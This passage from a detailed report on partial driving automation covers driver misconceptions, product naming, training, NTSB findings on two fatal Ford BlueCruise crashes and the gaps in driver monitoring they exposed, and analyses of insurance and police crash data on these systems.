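Merging the modes of a hands-free car would be harder, because the driver's duties differ between them. A carmaker could require hands on the wheel everywhere, or switch off automated steering outside mapped roads. Either change would give drivers less to keep track of, but would also remove something customers pay for.

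Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a more informative interface. Over three weeks, 40 people drove a simulated Level 2 car that stopped steering or controlling its speed in sharp bends, fog or heavy traffic, or where lane markings were missing. Some had a basic visual display. The others also had sounds, feedback through the steering wheel and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits.

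The people with the richer display knew more about the automation's limits in bends and traffic, though in traffic their average score was only 3.8 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for the others. They kept closer to the centre of the lane after the automation stopped in fog, but did no better in bends or without lane markings. They also reported a higher workload, and their trust in the automation rose more. More trust may be reasonable if the car reliably signals its limits, but an indicator can't warn of a limit or failure that the car doesn't detect.

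### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

Some drivers overrate what partial automation can do. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, in which 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving.

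With about 200 people per system, the figures for Super Cruise and Autopilot could be off by about seven percentage points either way. The gap between them and ProPILOT Assist is too large to be explained by chance, but it could have several causes. ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel and let drivers steer without switching it off. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men. People who want a car to drive itself may also be more likely to buy a hands-free one. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) conclude that design seems to contribute, but caution that the results may not apply to other owners.

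The answers are also ambiguous. Someone who is "comfortable treating" a car as self-driving might read a book on the motorway, or might sit back with their hands in their lap and watch the road. Many Super Cruise owners may have meant the second, because reading would lead the camera system to trigger a warning. In GM's data from the road, drivers responded to about 90% of attention reminders before the reminders escalated. The survey therefore shows that many owners hold a worrying attitude, but it does not show that half of them drive as if nobody needed to watch the road.

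Owners' reports of specific events seem more reliable. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said they had at some point had a lockout, in which the system switches off and will not restart. GM's data show lockouts in about a third of the cars whose owners used Super Cruise, which is reasonably close. Some survey respondents had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout, so some regular users also lose track of which mode the system is in.

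Some drivers misuse partial automation even though they understand it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study by Nordhoff and colleagues based on interviews with 103 Tesla users. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better information could help the inexperienced or unsure drivers, but those who knowingly break the rules need enforcement.

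Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty percent chose human misunderstanding or misuse of driving assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. The survey measured the specialists' opinions, not how often misuse causes crashes, and was paid for by Brembo, an Italian brake maker.

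### Why monitoring is only a partial remedy

Suppose a driver is travelling at 70 mph in hands-free mode and sees a stationary truck 200 metres ahead. The car needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has about four seconds to start braking. A driver who believes the car will brake may spend those seconds waiting for it to do so. The driver's eyes stay on the road throughout, so the camera detects nothing that would trigger a warning.

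Monitoring may help drivers who overestimate their cars notice a failure sooner, but it doesn't correct their belief. In the IIHS survey, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, even though the system checked their attention with a camera. Most people surveyed also said that attention reminders made them feel safer. That feeling could do harm if drivers assume that no alert means the car is handling the road ahead, but the survey didn't test whether they do.

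Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found, in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their general trust in it did not. This is another reason to focus on specific beliefs. In the Volvo study, by contrast, drivers who reported high trust were more likely to crash, but the researchers had asked specifically about trust in the car to handle the obstacle.

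### What names can change

People form some of these beliefs before they use the system. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five product names, without the brands, and said what they thought would be safe to do while using each system. IIHS reported that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names.

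Super Cruise, one of the other names, does allow drivers to let go of the wheel, so most people underestimated it in that respect. Teoh also found less variation among the four other names, although they ranged from "Super Cruise" to "Traffic Jam Assist". Avoiding an unusually misleading name may therefore matter more than choosing a very modest one. Some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word from that of the product's reputation.

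A 2018 survey by AAA, the US motoring organisation, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems' Ability* (2018). This figure has a similar weakness, because it combines the names and readers can't tell which one misled people.

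In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness used invented names, which avoided the effects of a real system's reputation. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and both sets of materials were accurate.

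The AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker in the road, although their materials said it wouldn't. On a 31-mile highway drive, they spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system unexpectedly switched off, they were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. This is some of the best evidence that beliefs affect behaviour, because the researchers changed the beliefs and then observed the driving. But they changed the name and the emphasis together, so the name alone may have had little effect.

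Tesla's European websites began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October, while its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla had offered the change while seeking European approval, after Germany's transport ministry objected that the old name was misleading, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026) reports that Tesla was already using the new name there by May. In California, Tesla phased out the Autopilot brand after the state threatened to suspend its sales over misleading marketing.

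The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, and the naming studies suggest that it will mislead fewer people who know nothing else about the product. The name will probably influence owners less, because they also learn from watching the car drive. Comparing European and US owners could test this, but the results would be hard to interpret because the European version is more restricted and the old name had years of publicity.

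### Tutorials and quizzes

Many drivers never receive training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) notes that formal instruction improves understanding but that most drivers learn mainly by trial and error. A carmaker could solve this by requiring a tutorial before first use, but would have to decide what to teach.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared the obvious approach to training drivers, listing what the car can't do, with training that emphasised the driver's responsibility. They found no difference between the two in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the system, and both lowered trust in situations where the system might fail.

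A later simulator experiment supports teaching drivers about their responsibility. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues gave every driver attention monitoring, so the experiment tested what training adds to it. When there was no cue to an upcoming event, drivers with responsibility training took fewer looks of three seconds or more at another task than drivers with no training or with training on the automation's limits. Drivers trained on the limits took over more slowly than those with no training, perhaps because they first spent time deciding whether the car could cope.

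This makes quizzes about a system's limits less promising. Someone can pass a quiz and still rely on the car too much. In a survey for her doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) found that knowing more about the limits of driver assistance had no significant effect on how much drivers who had used it trusted it or intended to rely on it. Training also failed to prevent some of the Volvo crashes. A short lesson about responsibility seems worth providing because it costs little, but a simulator session can't show whether its effects last after the car has driven well for months.

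### What experience teaches

Defenders of supervision can reply that owners learn their cars' limits better than any tutorial could teach them. Some evidence supports this. In Monsaingeon and colleagues' experiment, people with either display learned more about several of the limits over three weeks. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers understood cruise control better after experiencing a failure, although their trust in it didn't change.

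But rare failures are harder to learn about this way. Suppose a car fails to recognise a certain kind of obstacle once in 20,000 miles of automated driving, and each owner uses the automation for 5,000 miles a year. About 78% of owners would go a year without seeing that failure, and their experience would support the false belief that the car can handle the obstacle.

AAA Foundation research, reported in Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2022), found that people who teach themselves to use driver assistance still have gaps in their knowledge. The IIHS survey also covered regular users, not beginners. Some who were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving may have known the common limits well and judged the remaining risk to be small. But owners can't reliably judge from personal experience the risk of a serious failure that happens once in many thousands of miles.

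Drivers also can't tell from how well a car drives whose job it is to watch the road. Mukherjee and colleagues quote NHTSA guidance that a high-performing Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. Drivers have to learn the difference from the carmaker, because both systems may drive perfectly until the driver has to take over, and only the Level 3 system requests that takeover.

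Software updates can make drivers' accurate knowledge out of date. During the Volvo field trial, an update changed how the car responded when drivers steered, so anyone used to the old version would have had to relearn how the car behaved.

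## What investigations of fatal crashes found

Drivers who overestimate their cars, or who have learned how little attention the alerts demand, usually avoid a crash, and crash investigators study the cases in which they don't. The most useful investigation for judging driver monitoring is one that the NTSB completed in March 2026, on two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. Both crashes happened with the two safeguards that defenders of supervision rely on in place. Each car had a camera watching the driver and was on a highway that Ford had mapped and approved for hands-free use.

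### San Antonio: short looks at the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's centre screen to a charging station. BlueCruise was holding the car at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the speed limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB couldn't determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda from behind and killed the Honda driver.

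The Honda should have been visible for about 12 seconds. The road was straight and lit, traffic was sparse, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A driver further ahead, who was controlling her speed manually, saw the Honda and changed lanes in time. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The camera system recorded where he was looking every 0.2 seconds during the last five seconds. The last column below applies Ford's five-second limit and 0.2-second reset.

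| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of look | Timer at the end of the look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | At least 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

The driver looked away for four of the five seconds, but the timer reset each time he looked forward, so he got no alert. The system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He could have been looking down at the screen or drowsy, but the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

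Every recorded look at the screen was under the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend, but the looks at the road were too short. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watching brief clips of road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. Vigilance researchers also found that people miss more when the events they are watching for are rare, and a stopped car in the middle lane of a quiet interstate is very rare. It is also hard to tell in 0.4 seconds that a car ahead is stationary, because the main cue is how fast its image grows.

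Even the earliest of the three forward looks probably came too late for him to stop. A car braking hard from 75 mph needs about 80 metres to stop, so he would have had to start braking about 2.4 seconds before impact. In a simulator study that the NTSB describes, drivers who had just looked up from a screen took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. He therefore needed to be watching the road about four seconds before impact. After that, he could still have swerved or reduced the force of the collision.

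### The alerts he had already received

The car had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time with a message and a sound. Each alert meant he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. If he had looked up within a second and kept watching the road, he would have had more than four seconds to recognise the danger before he had to brake.

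The later alert therefore came in time, and it seems to have made him look up, because three seconds later the car was no longer alerting him. But by then he was looking at the screen again, so the alert had not got him to supervise the car.

Ford's warning sequence also restarted each time, so the alert 8 seconds before impact was at the same stage as the one 21 seconds earlier. A driver who needs two alerts so close together is probably not supervising. A car that counted alerts could respond to the second by slowing down or ending hands-free driving.

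The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit of ten. It added the four seconds of looking away recorded at the end to the two long looks away that triggered the alerts, which lasted five to eight seconds each. But the look that triggered the earlier alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it falls outside the last 30 seconds. Counting only the time the driver is known to have looked away within those 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit. Any glances the car didn't record would add to this.

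Even so, the rule might not have helped much. On these figures, the driver would have reached the ten-second limit between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, depending on how long the two long looks lasted. A warning would have come at most six seconds before the alert he received. If he had watched the road for two seconds between the long looks, the count would have restarted, and the warning would have come later or not at all.

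A longer reset would probably have made more difference. Under the two-second reset in Euro NCAP's 2025 protocol, none of his last three looks at the road would have counted as renewed attention. If the car had kept warning him until he met that standard, it would still have been warning him at impact or would have started to slow down.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The limit there was 45 mph, and BlueCruise was holding her Ford at about 72 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed the drivers of both stopped cars. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

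The camera system recorded the woman as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact suggests otherwise. It shows the edge of a dark rectangular object that resembles a phone in her left hand, which is apparently at the top of the steering wheel.

Because of this image, the NTSB ran the test in a parked Mach-E where the camera system classified looking at a phone as looking at the road. Investigators adjusted the seat, the wheel and a volunteer's posture until the camera's view matched the image from the crash. The camera's view showed only the bottom of the phone. The phone was also in almost the same direction as the road, so more precise eye tracking wouldn't solve the problem. The car would have to detect the phone itself, perhaps with a camera mounted somewhere else.

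The test shows that she could have used a phone this way without getting an alert, not that she did. Investigators never obtained data from the phone, and the records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The volunteer was also three inches taller than she was, so his position may not have matched hers exactly.

The driver received an alert 26 seconds before impact. Three seconds later the system recorded her eyes on the road, and she got no more alerts. She may have put the phone down or raised it to where it didn't trigger alerts, much as Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel to avoid alerts. The NTSB favours the second explanation, but it couldn't interview her and doesn't know how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

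She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a laboratory found signs of cannabis use. She might have failed to react even with a clear view of the road. Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when driving without automation, and about 30% of US road deaths occur in crashes involving alcohol impairment. The Philadelphia crash is therefore weak evidence about how well sober people supervise partial automation.

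It does reveal a gap in the monitoring, because Ford's camera system checks for distraction but not impairment. BlueCruise may have kept her in her lane better than she would have alone. But a car that steers itself may make drunk people more willing to drive, and we can't tell from one crash which effect is larger. In 2021 Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to require technology against impaired driving in new cars by November 2024. The department missed that deadline, and the NTSB repeated its call for such a requirement.

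### What the operating limits did not prevent

Both crashes happened on Blue Zone roads, but a map can't show a car that has just stopped. In Philadelphia, the roadworks had shifted the lanes and narrowed them to 11 feet, which was still within Ford's limits. The car's map listed the normal speed limit of 55 mph, not the temporary 45 mph limit.

Both cars were also traveling above 65 mph, too fast for their adaptive cruise control to respond to stationary vehicles. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed.

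The Philadelphia data support Ford's assessment. The combined radar and camera system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. The car brakes only at 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The driver was in practice the only safeguard against hitting a stopped car on a dark highway at these speeds.

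A lower speed would have helped in Philadelphia. The driver could see at least 160 metres ahead, which gave him or her about five seconds at 71 mph and would have given almost eight at 45. But another car swerved out of the Mach-E's lane shortly before the crash and may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. The NTSB also thinks the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to work at 45 mph, because the model had done well in tests at up to about 50 mph.

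Ford's optional feature for following speed limits would have had less effect. At its maximum tolerance of 20 mph, it could have let the car go 65 mph even if it had read the roadwork signs correctly. Ford's system doesn't record whether the feature is active, but the car was going faster than 65 mph, so the NTSB infers that the driver hadn't switched it on.

Better automatic braking could make more difference. A federal standard that most new cars must meet by September 2029 requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. That would cover a car going through the Philadelphia roadworks at 45 mph. At higher speeds, up to 90 mph, the brakes must activate but don't have to prevent a collision. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary car at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from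 62 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

Better braking therefore looks like a more dependable remedy for these two crashes than better monitoring, because it wouldn't have needed either driver to look up. But the standard doesn't guarantee effective braking at 74 mph, because a carmaker could comply with brakes that activate too late to reduce the impact much at that speed.

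### Earlier crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the board's chair, Homendy, says that the board had already investigated four crashes of Teslas using Autopilot and that overreliance on automation played a role in all of them. These cars judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla hit a truck after Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. In 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, hit a stationary fire truck, and another in Mountain View, whose driver had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on, hit a highway crash barrier. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla hit a truck in a crash that closely resembled the one in Williston.

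Monitoring still relied on steering-wheel torque in the last of these crashes. During the Williston investigation, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to find a better way to monitor drivers and to stop their systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for. Ford made no Level 2 cars at the time, but its later BlueCruise system monitored drivers with a camera and allowed hands-free use only on mapped roads. Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

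The camera was an improvement because it detects a driver staring at a phone in their lap. Ford's monitoring still had gaps, though narrower ones, and at 75 mph a few seconds of inattention are enough for a fatal crash.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require that the monitoring in every new Level 2 car warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and time its alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. The board asked Ford to make the same changes and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

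The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. It asked NHTSA for monitoring standards in 2020, and the agency had issued none by the time of the BlueCruise report. The recommendations to Ford apply only to its new vehicles, so cars already on the road could keep the 0.2-second reset unless Ford decides to change it. Shepardson reported that Homendy said the two crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

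A Ford spokesperson said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". Ford also said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

The point about defects doesn't address the board's main criticism, which is of the design. The timer and the cruise control both worked as Ford intended. The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia but misleading for San Antonio, where the driver of the car that was hit was drunk but police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

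Regulators could still find a defect. NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which listed four crashes, two of them fatal. Shepardson reported that the agency had three BlueCruise investigations pending by 31 March 2026.

Homendy is more cautious about her own driving than the recommendations would require. She says she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane centering, because "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

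### Why case reports can't show how often monitoring fails

Investigations of fatal crashes don't show how many crashes alerts prevent. If alerts prevented 99 of every 100 crashes that inattention would otherwise cause, investigators would see only the remaining one, and their report would describe alerts that the driver ignored or never received. Each report would read much the same if alerts prevented no crashes. There would be more crashes to investigate, but the number investigated also depends on how far people drive with the system on and whether anyone reports the crashes. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

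A single case can still expose a design weakness. Ford's timer, for example, allowed a man to look away 80% of the time while the system classified him as attentive. Cases can also disprove general claims, such as the claim that a camera and mapped roads together ensure supervision. But they can't show how often a weakness causes crashes.

It is also hard to tell from a case report whether the automation made the crash more likely. In both crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford avoided the stopped car, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. This suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision, but it doesn't show that people driving by hand generally do better, because investigations start from cases in which a driver failed to avoid a collision. The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation, but people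 also look at navigation screens and phones when they drive by hand.

The best evidence that automation mattered in San Antonio is the driver's two long looks away from the road before the alerts. Few people steering by hand at 75 mph could look away for five seconds and stay in their lane. Without BlueCruise, the driver would probably have looked up sooner or noticed the car drifting.

Case reports have the same weakness when used to design better rules. A rule that ended hands-free driving after two alerts within 30 seconds would have applied to the San Antonio driver before he reached the Honda. The rule's value depends partly on how many drivers get two alerts that close together on ordinary trips and arrive safely, because those drivers might come to resent the system or turn it off. Ford may be able to estimate that number, because it collects records of these alerts from a random sample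 of its cars.

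## Insurance claims and police-reported crashes

To learn whether partial automation changes the number of crashes, researchers need records that include cars that didn't crash. Insurers have such records for millions of vehicles. The records show which cars have partial automation but not whether it was on at the time of a crash, and this gap causes most of the difficulties in this research.

### How insurers' data are compared

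The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) is an affiliate of IIHS, and car insurers fund both. Its data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS. When a feature is optional, the carmaker tells HLDI which cars have it, and HLDI compares how often cars of the same model and year lead to claims with and without the feature. It measures exposure in insured vehicle years, so one car insured for a year counts the same as two cars insured for six months each.

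Two kinds of claim matter most here. Property damage liability insurance pays for damage a driver does to other people's vehicles and property, so running into the car in front usually leads to such a claim. Collision insurance pays for damage to the driver's own car, including damage from hitting a tree or barrier.

HLDI adjusts its comparisons for factors including the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, and the local density of vehicles. It can't adjust for things that insurers don't record, such as how carefully someone drives. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) acknowledges that people who pay extra for these options may differ from people who don't.

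### Claims for BMWs, Minis and Nissans

The BMW study covers 8 million insured vehicle years of BMWs and Minis. BMW sold the relevant features in packages that each added to the one below, so HLDI could compare partial automation with the package just below it. The table shows the change in claims relative to cars with none of these features. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

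| Package | Property damage claims | Collision claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings and emergency braking | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) |
| The above, plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7) |
| The above, plus lane centering and an alert for crossing traffic | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) |

The last package, Driving Assistant Plus, provides partial automation. Cars with it had almost exactly as many property damage claims as cars with adaptive cruise control alone, so adding lane centering seems not to have reduced these claims.

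Property damage claims were 13% lower without adaptive cruise control and 25% lower with it, but better emergency braking could explain the whole difference. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

The results for the 2017–19 Nissan Rogue were similar. Rogues with warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer property damage claims. Those that also had adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, had no further reduction, and collision claims changed little with any of the features.

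These studies are large, but the comparison that shows the effect of adding lane centering to adaptive cruise control uses much less data. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) described HLDI's previous study of the same BMWs as by far the broadest on partial automation. It had about 120,000 insured vehicle years with the full package, and even fewer with adaptive cruise control but no lane centering. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals in the table suggests that adding lane centering could change property damage claims by anything from a 15% decrease to a 16% increase.

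### How a real benefit can disappear

Partial automation can prevent a crash only while it is on, and most claims come from other driving. HLDI's records don't include the type of road or crash, so any benefit on motorways is mixed in with scrapes in car parks. Some illustrative numbers show how much this dilution matters. Suppose 15% of claims arise where the system can be used, drivers have it on for half of that driving, and it prevents 20% of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on. The reduction in total claims is

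0.15 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 1.5%

A 20% reduction in crashes while the system is on would matter to the drivers who use it, but it would reduce total claims by only 1.5%, a change HLDI couldn't detect in the BMW data. On the same assumptions, a system that prevented every crash while it was on would reduce claims by only 7.5%, which is also well within the uncertainty. A system that doubled the crash rate while it was on would raise claims by 7.5%, which HLDI could also easily miss. Claims data alone therefore provide very little evidence about how safe a car is while partial automation is driving it.

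The true dilution may be worse than in this example. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of a type that partial automation could plausibly prevent. The share of insurance claims must be even smaller, since many claims come from minor bumps that nobody reports to the police.

On average, drivers also use these systems for less than half their miles on suitable roads. In the Volvo field trial, drivers had Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. Cadillac owners who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of their miles on suitable roads, but 28% of equipped cars were never driven with it on. If all equipped cars covered similar distances, the average across them was about 29%.

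Dilution is a much smaller problem for emergency braking, because most drivers leave it on all the time. It is almost absent for driverless cars, because the automation does all the driving. Results such as those in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* are therefore easier to interpret, but they concern Level 4 automation and don't show whether supervision works.

### Police reports from 17 states

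Cicchino tried to reduce the dilution by using police reports, which record where and how a crash happened. She examined the BMW and Nissan models that HLDI had studied, in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted crashes on limited-access roads in which the study car rear-ended another vehicle, and those in which it unintentionally left its lane. She used odometer readings to estimate how far the cars had travelled, and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

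On these roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. But Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking, the fairer baseline, had 49% fewer. Compared with that baseline, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

To test whether the system caused the 26% reduction, Cicchino also looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation on such roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT Assist steers only when it is following another vehicle. If the system was preventing the crashes, the difference between the two groups of cars should have been much smaller there.

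The table gives incidence rate ratios comparing Rogues with ProPILOT Assist to Rogues with only the crash avoidance feature for that type of crash.

| | Rear-end crashes | Lane departures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited-access roads | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The difference did not shrink on the slow roads, and for rear-end crashes the estimated reduction was larger there, at 43%. Something other than the use of partial automation must therefore explain much of the difference between these cars, a problem known as confounding.

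### Headlights, buyers and roads

Headlights are a likely confounder. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on limited-access roads at night, dawn and dusk than Rogues with lane departure prevention alone. In daylight the unadjusted rates were much closer, at 5.9 and 6.7 crashes per 100 million miles. Better headlights could explain the larger difference in the dark, where partial automation has no obvious reason to work so much better.

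IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues of those years poor unless the buyer chose a premium package. Cicchino inferred from Nissan's marketing materials that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights rated acceptable. She had no record of which headlights each car had, so she couldn't adjust for them.

Headlights probably explain only part of the difference. Other IIHS research found that cars with acceptable headlights have about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones, which is far less than 43%. Headlights should also matter less for rear-end crashes, because the vehicle in front has its own lights.

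The buyers may have differed too. People who pay extra for driver assistance may be more cautious than people of the same age and sex who don't, or may have different daily routines. Either difference could lower their crash rate on every kind of road, whether or not they switch the system on.

Another possible difference is that buyers of ProPILOT Assist drove more on limited-access roads than other owners did, which would favour partial automation. Odometer readings don't show which roads people drove on, so Cicchino had to divide the crashes on each type of road by the total miles on all roads. Suppose the buyers did 50% of their driving on limited-access roads and 30% on slow roads, while other owners did 40% on each. The buyers would have had 25% more opportunity to crash on limited-access roads and 25% less on slow ones. Correcting for this would make the reduction in rear-end crashes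 41% on limited-access roads and 24% on slow roads.

So the comparison with slow roads is inconclusive and could hide a benefit. But Cicchino had no data showing that the buyers drove on different roads, and in this example the 24% reduction on slow roads would still need another explanation.

If the slow-road result instead reflects every difference between the groups except the automation, dividing the limited-access result by it (0.74 / 0.57) gives about 1.3. That would mean partial automation increased rear-end crashes on limited-access roads by 30%. But the plausible range is roughly 0.8 to 2.0, so this calculation doesn't show harm either. The study included only 73 rear-end crashes on limited-access roads by Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, and 54 on slow roads.

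For BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane departures because of differences in emergency braking. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer lane departures on limited-access roads than cars with lane departure prevention alone. The confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Cicchino's method can detect a large benefit. She found a 49% reduction from emergency braking on the Rogue, close to the 49% to 50% in earlier studies of many makes. But emergency braking is on nearly all the time, and hundreds of the crashes in her data involved cars that had it.

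### Teslas before and after Autopilot

An older HLDI study avoided some of the problems with comparing different buyers by comparing claims for Tesla Model S cars with the same sensors before and after Autopilot became available. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes how Tesla put new sensors in the cars and later switched on features by software update, including Autopilot in October 2015.

Collision claims fell by 13% after the update. Property damage claims and three kinds of injury claim did not change. The drop in collision claims is the most favourable result for partial automation in HLDI's studies. It makes some sense, because collision insurance covers the single-car crashes that lane centering might prevent.

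But HLDI couldn't tell which owners had paid for Autopilot or which of them used it. The "before" period lasted only nine months, and Tesla had activated emergency braking about two months into it, so the braking may have caused some of the drop. The drop also seems too large to be due to Autopilot alone. Under the assumptions in the dilution example, even a perfect system would reduce claims by only 7.5%. Unless Model S owners used Autopilot for much more of their driving than the example assumes, something else must have contributed.

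HLDI also compared Model S cars that had the new sensors with older ones that didn't. The newer cars had 11% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer claims for injuries to people outside the car. These figures combine the effects of Autopilot, emergency braking and blind spot warnings, so they don't show that Autopilot helped. Claims for injuries to the newer cars' own occupants were 29% or 39% higher, depending on the type of insurance, and HLDI couldn't explain why.

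### Mazda's bundles

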